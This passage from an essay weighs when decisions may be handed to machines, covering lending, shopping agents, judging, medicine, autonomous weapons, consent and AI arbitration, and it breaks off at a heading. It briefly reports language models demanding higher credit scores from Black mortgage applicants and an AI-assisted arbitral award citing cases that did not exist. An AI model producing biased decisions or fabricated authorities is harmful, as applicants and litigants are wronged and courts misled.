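If the refusal relied on a consumer report, the lender must also name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. Some states are adding their own rules, and Colorado's new AI rules also cover debt collection and the management of existing loans, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

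An American who is refused credit must be given reasons whether a person or a program decided, but has no general right to human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives Europeans a right to human review only if a machine decided. The American approach is fairer to people wrongly refused by a human. However, the duty to give reasons protects people refused by a program better than those refused by a loan officer, because a program's stated reasons are easier to check.

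### Does automated lending discriminate less?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, argues that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide how best to use it (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). The evidence partly supports her claim about access, but the effect depends on the kind of automation a bank adopts.

The best-known study, published by Robert Bartlett and colleagues in 2022, examined American mortgages on which someone other than the lender bore most of the risk of default, so differences in that risk could not easily explain differences in interest rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year. A 2019 draft of the study found that lenders using algorithms discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The published version is more cautious. Online lenders had smaller gaps in interest rates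 on some government-insured mortgages, but about the same gaps as other lenders on loans backed by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues found clearer benefits in the emergency loans that the US government guaranteed during the pandemic. After small banks automated their processing, they made a larger share of these loans to Black-owned businesses. This shows that automation can remove bias from handling applications, but because the government bore the risk, it reveals little about bias in predicting who will repay.

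More accurate predictions can also widen gaps between racial groups. Andreas Fuster and colleagues simulated replacing a simpler statistical model of mortgage default with machine learning. Slightly more people would get loans, but Black and Hispanic borrowers would gain less than white borrowers, and differences in interest rates would grow. The study compares two models, so it does not show that a loan officer would be fairer.

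Language models may add bias. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several of them mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as white applicants. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the gap, but a bank would have to know that this instruction was needed.

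Automation seems most likely to reduce discrimination where it removes a loan officer's discretion. It does not help when the data reflect past discrimination. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. A program can use such a proxy without anyone intending to discriminate, so a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will not cover it. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to stop applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to unintentional discrimination. Two organisations sued the bureau in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

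### Agents that spend their users' money

In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the company's personal AI agents, called Dots, shop for their users. As in trading, the person who chooses the machine is also the one whose money it spends. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent can pay without seeing the card details, and existing protections for disputed card payments still apply.

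For now, users of ChatGPT Wallet do not delegate the decision to buy, because they review the items and the total, then approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). But someone approving a twentieth grocery order may no longer read the list, and OpenAI expects users to hand over more of the process in time.

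Even if users let their agents buy things without asking, it does not follow that the agents may also borrow, invest and sign contracts for them. In each case, users would be delegating decisions about their own affairs, but the cases differ in how bad the agent's mistakes can be.

A user can limit how much an agent spends on purchases. An agent with $80 for groceries can waste at most $80, and the shop may take the food back. But borrowing commits income that the user has not earned yet, and missed payments can damage her credit record for years. Buying with a credit card is also borrowing if the user does not pay the bill in full. At 24% a year, an unpaid $600 costs about $12 in interest in the first month. An agent's spending limit should therefore depend on what the user can repay, not on how much credit the card allows.

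People can use a machine to help them borrow without delegating the decision to it. PYMNTS reports that 63% of US adults would let an AI agent compare credit offers, which is a sensible use if the user makes the choice. But an agent that shows the user only three of forty offers has made most of the decision, and if lenders pay to be included, its selection may not be in the user's interest.

Investing has a stronger precedent, because automated advisers have managed portfolios for years under instructions that customers agree to in advance. An investor who buys ordinary shares without borrowing can lose no more than she put in. The greater danger is to other people's savings, because a user can accept the risk only for her own. If ten million users have agents based on the same model, and they all sell on the same news, they could cause the herding that the central bank is testing for.

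Letting a machine buy things gives the least support for letting it sign contracts. A lease or an employment contract can restrict where someone lives or works, and a spending limit doesn't protect against a clause that gives up the right to sue. American law already recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if their actions can be attributed to the person they bind, so a user may be bound by terms she never read. Many people don't read the terms now, which lowers the standard an agent has to meet. An agent that reads every clause might well do better than they do with a routine software licence. For a lease, it could explain the unusual clauses and leave the signing to the user.

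## Is a person owed a human decision-maker?

Many objections to automated lending, medicine and warfare would not apply to a machine that made few enough mistakes. Some would still apply, such as the argument that a judge should be someone who could be put on trial. Several philosophers argue more broadly that people are sometimes owed a human decision-maker even if a machine would decide more accurately. If they are right, M, which measures how morally bad it is to leave the decision to a machine, includes a wrong that no gain in accuracy can remove.

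Parity arguments challenge the idea that a person is owed a human decision-maker, because people already accept scores that rank patients for liver transplants, artillery strikes on unseen soldiers and court hearings that last a few minutes. These practices may not provide whatever a person is owed either.

### Respect for an enemy

The philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons but accepts much of the case for them. In 2016 he wrote that machines might become more reliable than people at identifying submarines, tanks or aircraft in areas with few civilians. His objection is based on respect and starts from Thomas Nagel's account of the rules of war. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even killing them, must be aimed at them "as a subject". A soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not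 to be attacked. When a machine picks the target, nobody asks whether the person it kills is a combatant.

Sparrow sees that this seems to rule out too much. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom she will kill, and soldiers who lay a mine cannot know. If the missile officer can respect people she will never see, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, since the weapon is arguably just her means of killing them. Sparrow concedes that respect is compatible with the officer not knowing who the victims will be, and with their identities not yet being determined.

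A critic could reply that the missile officer, like the mortar crew in Leveringhaus's example, has at least judged that there is a legitimate target. But this is true only of well-informed strikes. A gunner who shells a wood because the enemy might be in it has not made a judgement about any particular person. Either he also fails to respect the people he kills, or respect requires less than a judgement about each of them.

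Sparrow therefore turns to what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity, even though it causes him no pain, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks that using a weapon can also show contempt, and that whether it does depends partly on convention. He treats widespread public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that sending one expresses contempt for its victims.

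This version of the argument does not count against artillery, driverless cars or liver scores, because the public does not generally see them as insults. But the objection now depends on public opinion. If people got used to autonomous weapons, using them would stop being disrespectful, even though the weapons and their victims had not changed. Sparrow accepts that conventions change and insists only that the duty to respect the enemy does not. The objection also depends on whose opinion counts. The people with most reason to feel insulted are those the weapon may kill, and they might see at least as much contempt in a drone pilot who watches them for a week before firing.

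### Grasping that a decision is hard

Linda Eggert, who thinks weapons must follow stricter rules than soldiers, also argues that some decisions call for what she calls moral receptiveness. A receptive person recognises moral considerations as moral, can work out how to weigh them in a new situation, cares about getting the answer right, and is troubled when every option means sacrificing somebody. Eggert suggests that this capacity may be decisive in criminal sentencing but is irrelevant to sorting recycling. She leaves open exactly where it matters, though she expects it to matter most in judgements about justice and in cases where innocent people's rights have to give way.

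*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes part of this idea more precise. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a judge cannot rank a community order above or below a short prison sentence. If the two were equal, adding a slightly better treatment programme to the community order would make it the better option. If she still cannot rank them, they were not equal. An AI agent that maximises a single score cannot treat options as incommensurable, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

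Some programs instead keep an option unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Wang points out that this does not identify hard choices either, since such a program could keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake as options. The argument applies less directly to language models, which can consider conflicting aims and write that a choice is hard.

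Eggert's view need not rule out the British liver formula. The formula reduces every comparison to a number and does not capture how agonising it is to choose between two dying patients, but people can face that choice when they set the rule. Wang describes American researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing livers between regions, identified those that were worse than others on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. If the policymakers understood whom they were sacrificing, the formula only applies their answer. Regulators could similarly decide in advance how a driverless car should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians.

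A legislature could say the same about a detailed sentencing formula. Eggert's best reply is that a liver formula needs a fairly short list of facts, while courts keep seeing defendants whose circumstances no legislature foresaw. This is a good reason to keep a receptive person in the courtroom, but it is mainly a reason to expect the formula to make mistakes. If a machine noticed new considerations as well as judges do, the only difference left would be that it did not care.

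Eggert thinks that this would still matter, and observes that we would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Like the sociopathic soldier, a psychopathic judge lacks what the machine lacks. Eggert accepts that such people should not make these decisions either, so her objection does not rest on a double standard. But she also has to say whether a judge must actually feel the difficulty of a case or only be capable of feeling it. A tired judge on her fortieth case of the day still has the capacity, though she may not be using it. If the capacity is enough, the defendant gains very little from it, but if the judge must actually feel the difficulty, many ordinary hearings fail the test.

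### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka bases the claim to a human decision-maker on relationships. Judges have duties to defendants, and doctors to their patients. Part of what they owe is "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a person. Susienka argues that someone must therefore accept the decision as her own, knowing what it will do to this particular person's life. A patient refused life-saving treatment is owed this even if every expert agrees with the machine, and an official who only reports the machine's answer does not provide it.

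Susienka also worries about the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may begin to ask whether the law is wrong. If citizens and officials hand such decisions to machines, they may lose the habit of asking such questions and the sense that their society's choices are theirs.

She limits the argument to decisions that are not urgent and that arise within existing relationships, such as those between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, and fellow citizens. These limits follow from her reasoning, since the duty comes from the relationship and nobody can owe a patient careful thought when there are only minutes to save the patient's life. She treats cars and weapons as separate problems, so her argument does not rule out a defibrillator, a braking system or an artillery strike. But opponents of autonomous weapons can therefore make little use of it. A patient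 waiting for an insurer's decision has a claim under her argument that a stranger targeted by a drone does not, even if the drone has an hour to decide whether to kill the stranger.

The liver formula is harder to exclude, because the patients have their own doctors and usually wait for weeks or months. Susienka could say that the surgeon bears the weight of accepting or refusing an offer on her patient's behalf, while the formula deals with competition between patients. But then nobody bears the weight of passing over a patient who later dies on the list. The arrangement may still be right, because a surgeon's close relationship with her own patient makes her badly placed to judge whether a stranger needs the liver more.

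Susienka adds that a machine judges people by statistics about others, while she writes that "I deserve a judgment about my case". Parity counts against her here, because a doctor's prognosis also comes from earlier patients, and a judge's sense of who is dangerous comes from earlier defendants. She goes too far when she writes that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. A patient who learns that an operation kills one person in 20 has learned something important about her own chances.

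Tamez and Symons raise a different challenge in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*. They argue that no technology can alter the dignity people have simply by being human, but that AI can alter the social standing of judges, which depends partly on their giving reasons for their decisions. This does not refute Susienka, who is concerned with failures to recognise people's worth, which Tamez and Symons agree are possible. But it does help separate defendants' interest in having their worth recognised from any interest judges have in keeping an honoured role, which defendants do not owe them.

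### Five minutes per case

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for each ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign or revise it.

Ten referees working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks to make 1,000 rulings at three hours each, but little more than a working day at five minutes each. Someone with no income might reasonably prefer the faster system. But a referee who signs twelve rulings an hour can hardly bear the weight of each one. Susienka foresees this problem and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people may become "moral crumple zones", kept mainly to absorb blame.

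A court that spends five minutes on each case without any AI has the same defect. Susienka can consistently demand longer hearings there too, but the comparison shows that her argument supports human judges only if they have the time to do what she describes. If a government will not pay for that time, the failure of recognition counts in H, the moral downside of leaving the decision to humans, as well as in M. The argument for a human judge then depends on accuracy and on whatever recognition five minutes allows.

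Consistent with this conclusion, Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, and that people mistreated by biased courts may prefer an AI judge and perhaps should be able to have one. But she worries that each such compromise gives governments less reason to train and hire people.

### From a moral claim to a legal right

Even if people sometimes have a moral claim to a human decision, it does not follow that the law should give them a general right to one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four justifications for such a right when the state grants benefits or uses force: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and the wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right.

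He thinks machines will often make fewer errors in high-volume decisions with plenty of past data. He also notes that most defendants speak through lawyers, so the law seems to protect their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses this change of emphasis.

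One of Huq's examples shows why people want more than that. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Taylor needed someone to correct the result, which is different from needing a human to make the original decision. Huq argues that the dispute is about when people get involved, since people also design and install the machines.

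Huq also makes a large exception, writing that machines should not be used for ethical or "otherwise morally charged judgments". On this view, a machine might predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but a person should decide how much risk justifies prison. The exception covers much of what worries Eggert and Susienka, which may be why Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision-maker, although Huq argues against it.

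The philosopher John Tasioulas supports a right to a human decision. He argued in 2022 that we should care about how people reach decisions as well as the results. He and Huq disagree less than it seems, because Huq seeks a justification that covers state decisions in general, while Tasioulas needs one that covers only some of them. A right limited to sentencing, for example, could survive most of Huq's criticisms.

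Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute a common argument for machine decision-makers, that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them. They reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair answer to anyone who only lists the failings of judges, but it does not answer a comparison that has already counted those considerations and still favours the machine.

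Politics may settle the legal question before philosophers agree. Shany (2023) finds that advocates have usually justified new human rights on three grounds: moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision could have all three and still be a bad idea for some decisions, such as eye screening for people who would otherwise see no clinician.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes?

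Sparrow's earlier argument against autonomous weapons, published in 2007, made the responsibility gap famous. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that its programmers are not to blame, because they could not fully predict or control what it would do. The officer who sent it is not to blame either, because her orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the machine itself would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

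The simplest reply is that unpredictability does not excuse the person who chose the weapon. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising program. Someone who knowingly switches it on is responsible for the harm, although nobody could have predicted it. A responsibility gap arises only if the machine is unpredictable because it acts independently, as a person does.

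Nyholm denies that present machines are independent in this way. They can pursue goals and follow rules, but they cannot discuss or defend what they do, and they work under people who set their goals and can stop or update them. He compares this to a bank robbery in which an adult directs a child who holds the gun. The child carries out most of the robbery, but we blame the adult. A commander who uses a military robot is in the adult's position.

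Nyholm thinks the difficult question is which humans are responsible, and that the answer depends on who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works. In 2016, Google accepted some responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus. The same year, a man died while using Tesla's Autopilot, and Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". There may be a principled reason for the companies' different responses, since Google's engineers were supervising their own car, whereas Tesla expected the driver to supervise his. This leaves open whether a driver could have supervised Autopilot well enough.

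Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lose control of a machine. An autonomous submarine that must stay silent for weeks is a plausible case, since its commander can neither stop nor update it. Nyholm's comparison also has a smaller problem, because the adult in the bank robbery is committing a crime from the start. A commander may test a weapon thoroughly and use it only where the law allows, and it may still kill a surrendering soldier. She is responsible for using it, but it may be unfair to blame her for the death.

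Human soldiers also make reasonable mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, and armies often fail to punish unreasonable ones. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. A fair comparison must count such cases in H.

In 2016 Sparrow softened the argument, writing that it probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the usual definition of these weapons requires. He thought some of the weapons then in development would have no agency and would simply carry out their commanders' intentions.

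### Why cars get a solution and weapons a ban

Dombrovszki objected that writers are more forgiving of the responsibility gap for cars than for weapons. Nyholm summarises one solution for cars, by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that it would be unfair to expect people in driverless cars to watch the road constantly in case of a rare accident. They think it would also be unfair to single out the owner whose car happens to hit someone, because every owner creates the same risk. They conclude that all owners should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

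Insurance can compensate the family of someone killed by a self-driving car, but it gives them nobody to punish. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. People may tolerate it on the roads because most fatal driving errors are not serious crimes even when humans make them. In war, however, some killings are crimes, and the threat of punishment is one of the few things that deter them. Few car owners have any reason to want a crash, but an officer who wanted a massacre could send a poorly tested autonomous weapon and blame the software afterwards.

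Courts are also easier to reach after a car crash than after a military strike. An injured pedestrian can usually sue the manufacturer in her own country, whereas a family bombed by a foreign army rarely gets a hearing. These differences are real, but states could reduce them. They could require weapons to keep full records, make one named officer responsible for each use, and make it a crime to deploy a weapon without adequate testing. If states refuse, opponents have good reason to distrust their weapons. The same states may be failing to prosecute their human soldiers, so this lack of accountability counts against autonomous weapons to the extent that machines make excuses easier.

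Treating the responsibility gap as decisive can also lead to more deaths. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and courts could fairly punish someone for 30 of those deaths, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60 and nobody would be to blame. Eggert sees value in being able to put wrongs right, but thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths so that someone can be blamed for them. If punishment prevents later killings, the comparison should also include the lives saved, which could reverse the result.

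The opposite danger is that the law blames someone too easily. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have deserved the conviction, but the company had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that nearly always worked.

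### Do people reject machines even when they get it right?

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports experiments with paid online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of the experiments, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it.

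| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Average of success and failure | 3.53 | 1.90 |

Participants preferred the human even when the surgery succeeded. They rated the machine that saved the child slightly below the doctor whose decision killed him, though the two ratings come from separate experiments with somewhat different wording.

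Many participants still wanted the machine's help. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone and only 4 chose the machine alone. The machine's accuracy also affected their choice, with 7% choosing it when it and the doctor were both right 75% of the time, and 72% when it was right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%.

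But when separate groups each rated only one decider, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference to the ratings. People seem to give accuracy its full weight only when they compare the two options side by side, as a parity argument requires.

Bigman and Gray also examined why people objected. In most of the experiments that tested this, the lower ratings were linked to two beliefs, that machines cannot fully think and that they cannot feel. In the scenario where surgery succeeded, only the belief about thinking made a significant difference. Giving the machine an emotional voice did not significantly raise its rating. These results fit Eggert's emphasis on understanding a little better than the idea that people mainly want a decider who feels for them.

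The experiments were done before capable language models became widespread, and more recent findings are mixed. In 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported that participants in four studies, 2,604 people in total, trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. The same year, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. People may accept a machine as a moral adviser but not as a judge, since participants in the 2026 court experiments by Chen and colleagues still rated machine decisions as less fair.

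These findings do not show that delegation is wrong. Many people once objected to women judges, but their discomfort did not show that defendants were owed a male judge. Participants in these studies were also mostly judging other people's cases, and a prisoner who expects a hostile parole board might answer differently.

Attitudes are better evidence of particular harms of delegation, such as insult or distrust of the courts. Giving in to them can also do harm. Huq notes that in 2018 community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig had a far lower success rate, so some families presumably waited longer for safe water.

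Attitudes matter more directly to Sparrow's objection, because he thinks convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. If that happens with weapons, his objection will be much weaker. A similar change in medicine would not weaken Susienka's objection, because a patient can be owed a doctor's full attention even after she has stopped expecting it.

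## Does consent make the difference?

A patient who is owed a doctor's full attention can usually agree to do without it. This suggests a simple reply to parity arguments. Patients, passengers and investors choose the machine, while defendants, civilians and enemy soldiers do not. If consent is what makes delegation acceptable in medicine, on the roads and in finance, we can't infer from those cases whether it is acceptable in courts or war.

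But people can agree to a risk without agreeing to who decides, and the reply treats these as the same thing.

### Agreeing to a risk and agreeing to a decider

In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case from 1983, a man had accepted the risks of kidney stone surgery and agreed to let one urologist perform it, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The state's supreme court held that operating on a patient who has not agreed to that surgeon is a battery, even if the operation does no harm.

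A person can consent to a risk of error or to a particular decider, but only consent to the decider bears directly on delegation. Accepting a risk makes errors less of a wrong whoever makes them. Suppose the human's errors would amount to 20 units of wrong and the machine's to 10. If accepting the risk halves the wrong of each error, the totals fall to 10 and 5, and the machine is still better. Accepting the risk can still indirectly favor the human. If being judged by a machine is itself a wrong of 8 units, the machine's total falls only from 18 to 13, while the human's falls from 20 to 10, so the human becomes the better choice. Agreeing to the machine as decider would remove those 8 units.

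| Person | Agreed to the risk? | Agreed to the machine as decider? |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Yes | Yes |
| Patient with an implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes |
| Patient whose hospital uses software to read scans | Usually | Often not |
| Pedestrian near a driverless taxi | No | No |
| Stranger who collapses near a public defibrillator | No | No |
| Defendant | No | No |
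| Volunteer soldier facing an autonomous weapon | Perhaps | No |

Most people accept the machine in at least two of the cases where nobody agreed to anything.

### When nobody agreed

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they never agreed to share it with drunk or tired drivers either.

Defibrillators in airports and railway stations are a harder case for anyone who thinks consent is essential. They analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and tell a bystander whether to give a shock. Some models give it without anyone pressing a button. The patient is unconscious, so the usual justification is that she would have agreed if she could. That justification supports using the machine at least as much as relying on a bystander, since anyone who would accept a bystander's guess would presumably prefer a more accurate machine. It fails only if there is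 evidence that this patient would have refused, such as a card in her wallet refusing resuscitation.

Defendants don't consent to a human judge, and enemy soldiers don't consent to being shot by a human. Lack of consent therefore counts equally in H and M, the moral downsides of leaving the decision to a human and to a machine, and is not by itself a reason to prefer the human.

The best reply is that deciding for people without their consent requires authority from another source, and that a machine may be unable to hold or exercise that authority. A judge gets hers from laws that appoint her, bind her and allow her removal, whereas a machine can't take an oath or lose its job in disgrace.

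In the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the judges disagreed about whether a legal decision requires a human mental process. An official had entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that seemed to waive most of the interest on a man's tax debt if he paid a lump sum. The court held by two to one that the tax office had not decided to waive anything, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. The dissenting judge argued that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with how agencies now make decisions.

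A legislature can avoid the problem by passing a law. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the results as the minister's own. But giving a machine's output legal force may not make it legitimate. Drivers accept having to obey a computer-controlled traffic light because the legislature settled in advance what a red light requires. It has not settled how much a burglar's terrible childhood should reduce his sentence, so somebody has to make that judgment on the public's behalf. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep human judges where the law leaves them discretion, but a poor one where the law fixes the penalty.

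Consent helps opponents of autonomous weapons even less. An army has no authority over enemy soldiers, whether a person or a machine selects the targets. If it may attack them, it is because they are liable to harm, so the question is again whether the person or the machine is better at recognising who is liable.

### What a patient needs to know

Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative and will not be punished for refusing.

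In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that opaque AI deprives patients of the information they need. They assume that AI will become more accurate than doctors, which would normally oblige doctors to follow it. But doctors are also supposed to share information with patients and make decisions with them. In one of their examples, a network ranks treatments for Mary, who has an aggressive breast cancer. It gives a high chance of success to removing both breasts and a low one to hormone treatment, which Mary would much prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each but can't explain why the network rates hormone treatment so low, because nobody knows. They conclude that Mary cannot make an informed choice.

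London's point about aspirin and lithium is an obvious objection, since patients have long consented to treatments that nobody could explain. Bjerring and Busch answer that a doctor who prescribes such a drug still knows who took part in the trials, how researchers tested it and how large the effect was. A network might instead rely on hundreds of variables, including coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, combined in a way that nobody can make sense of.

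This answer compares the evidence for a drug with the inner workings of a network, but researchers can also test a network's recommendations in a trial. Suppose a trial found that, among women like Mary, 80% were free of cancer five years after surgery and 70% after hormone treatment. She could then decide whether ten percentage points were worth losing both breasts, even if nobody could explain the difference. In the example, there are so many variables that it is almost impossible to check the network in a controlled experiment. Mary would then have good reason to doubt its ranking, but mainly because nobody had tested it.

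Still, an explanation can sometimes let a patient correct the machine's ranking in a way that trial results cannot. Suppose the machine ranks hormone treatment low because many women stop taking the pills, but Mary knows that she would keep taking them. She can use this knowledge to correct the ranking only if she knows the reason for it.

Bjerring and Busch discuss AI that advises a doctor, but a patient needs different information to consent to letting someone or something else decide. She can sensibly tell a surgeon to do whatever seems best once the operation is under way, even though she won't follow the surgeon's reasoning. Similarly, Mary could let a machine choose her treatment if she knew that it was choosing, how often it was wrong about women like her, and what it was designed to achieve. Its aim matters because a machine designed to maximise survival might be excellent at that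 task and still be the wrong decider for someone who cares more about avoiding surgery.

### Refusing the machine

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2019 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They cited the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they want, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about what AI will do to healthcare and society. The last reason is unusual because it would let a patient refuse a system even if she believes it is best for her.

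The right to refuse the machine is easy to defend when the human option is merely less accurate. Competent adults may refuse treatment altogether, so they can presumably choose a less accurate diagnosis. But the right does not guarantee that a human will be available, and the human may cost more or take longer.

Suppose a clinic offers a free machine reading of a scan today, or a radiologist's reading in six weeks for $200. If the radiologist's time costs the clinic $200, the charge is not a penalty, though a patient who doesn't have $200 has no real alternative. If it costs only $60, the other $140 puts pressure on her to accept the machine. Also, if patients waited only one week before the clinic bought the machine and dismissed most of its radiologists, those who refuse the machine are now worse off than if the clinic had never bought it.

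A health service could guarantee patients a human reading of their scans at the old price and speed. But as more patients chose the machine, the service would be paying radiologists to wait for the few who refused, with money that could treat other people. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the guarantee for diagnoses that lead to drastic treatment and drop it for routine screening.

For some decisions, an individual right to refuse is impossible. A patient waiting for a liver cannot have a surgeon rank her while the formula ranks everyone else, because moving her up the list would move another patient down.

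### Arbitration, where the parties choose their judge

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private judge settle their dispute and to accept the result. The arbitrator's power comes from that agreement, so arbitration is the clearest test of whether consent can justify letting a machine decide.

The American Arbitration Association, which received 580,000 cases in 2025, launched a service called the AI Arbitrator that November. The service accepts only two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles only claims for money and can't be used for binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes*. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and one of its officials stressed that "no one can force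 you to do it", the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) come close to meeting the conditions for valid consent. By choosing the process, both sides agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision" and that a human arbitrator will review and finalise it. The claimant pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to agree. If it declines, the association refunds the fee, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to use the association.

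The AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and both sides can correct the summaries. It also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, and the human may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing it. The parties never see the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, so they can't tell whether the human rewrote it or only signed it. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. They should be told, because the AI may in effect have decided a case that they agreed to have a human decide.

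Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing.

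If consent were enough, two building firms could agree to have their dispute decided without a human. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* rejects this and says human judgment gives the process its legitimacy. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* also raises the possibility that a losing party could challenge an AI-drafted award, because the New York Convention, under which most countries enforce foreign awards, refers to awards "made by arbitrators".

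Neither point shows that the firms' consent would be invalid. Companies already sign contracts in which a formula or a published index sets the price, and they have to pay that price. Two firms could also promise to pay whatever amount a machine decides. The state might decline to enforce the result as an arbitration award, but it would be hard to say that the decision had wronged either firm.

In August 2025 a Quebec arbitrator who had relied on AI without any such agreement dismissed a claim by an association of residential care providers. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. It held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the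 Law* by Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the decision as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

Quebec courts cannot normally annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. People who choose arbitration accept that risk, but these parties had not agreed to let anyone other than the arbitrator decide. The case is an imperfect illustration, though. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that the problem was the reliance on invented authorities, not the use of AI itself. If the citations had been real, perhaps nobody would have noticed the delegation.

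### Clauses that nobody reads

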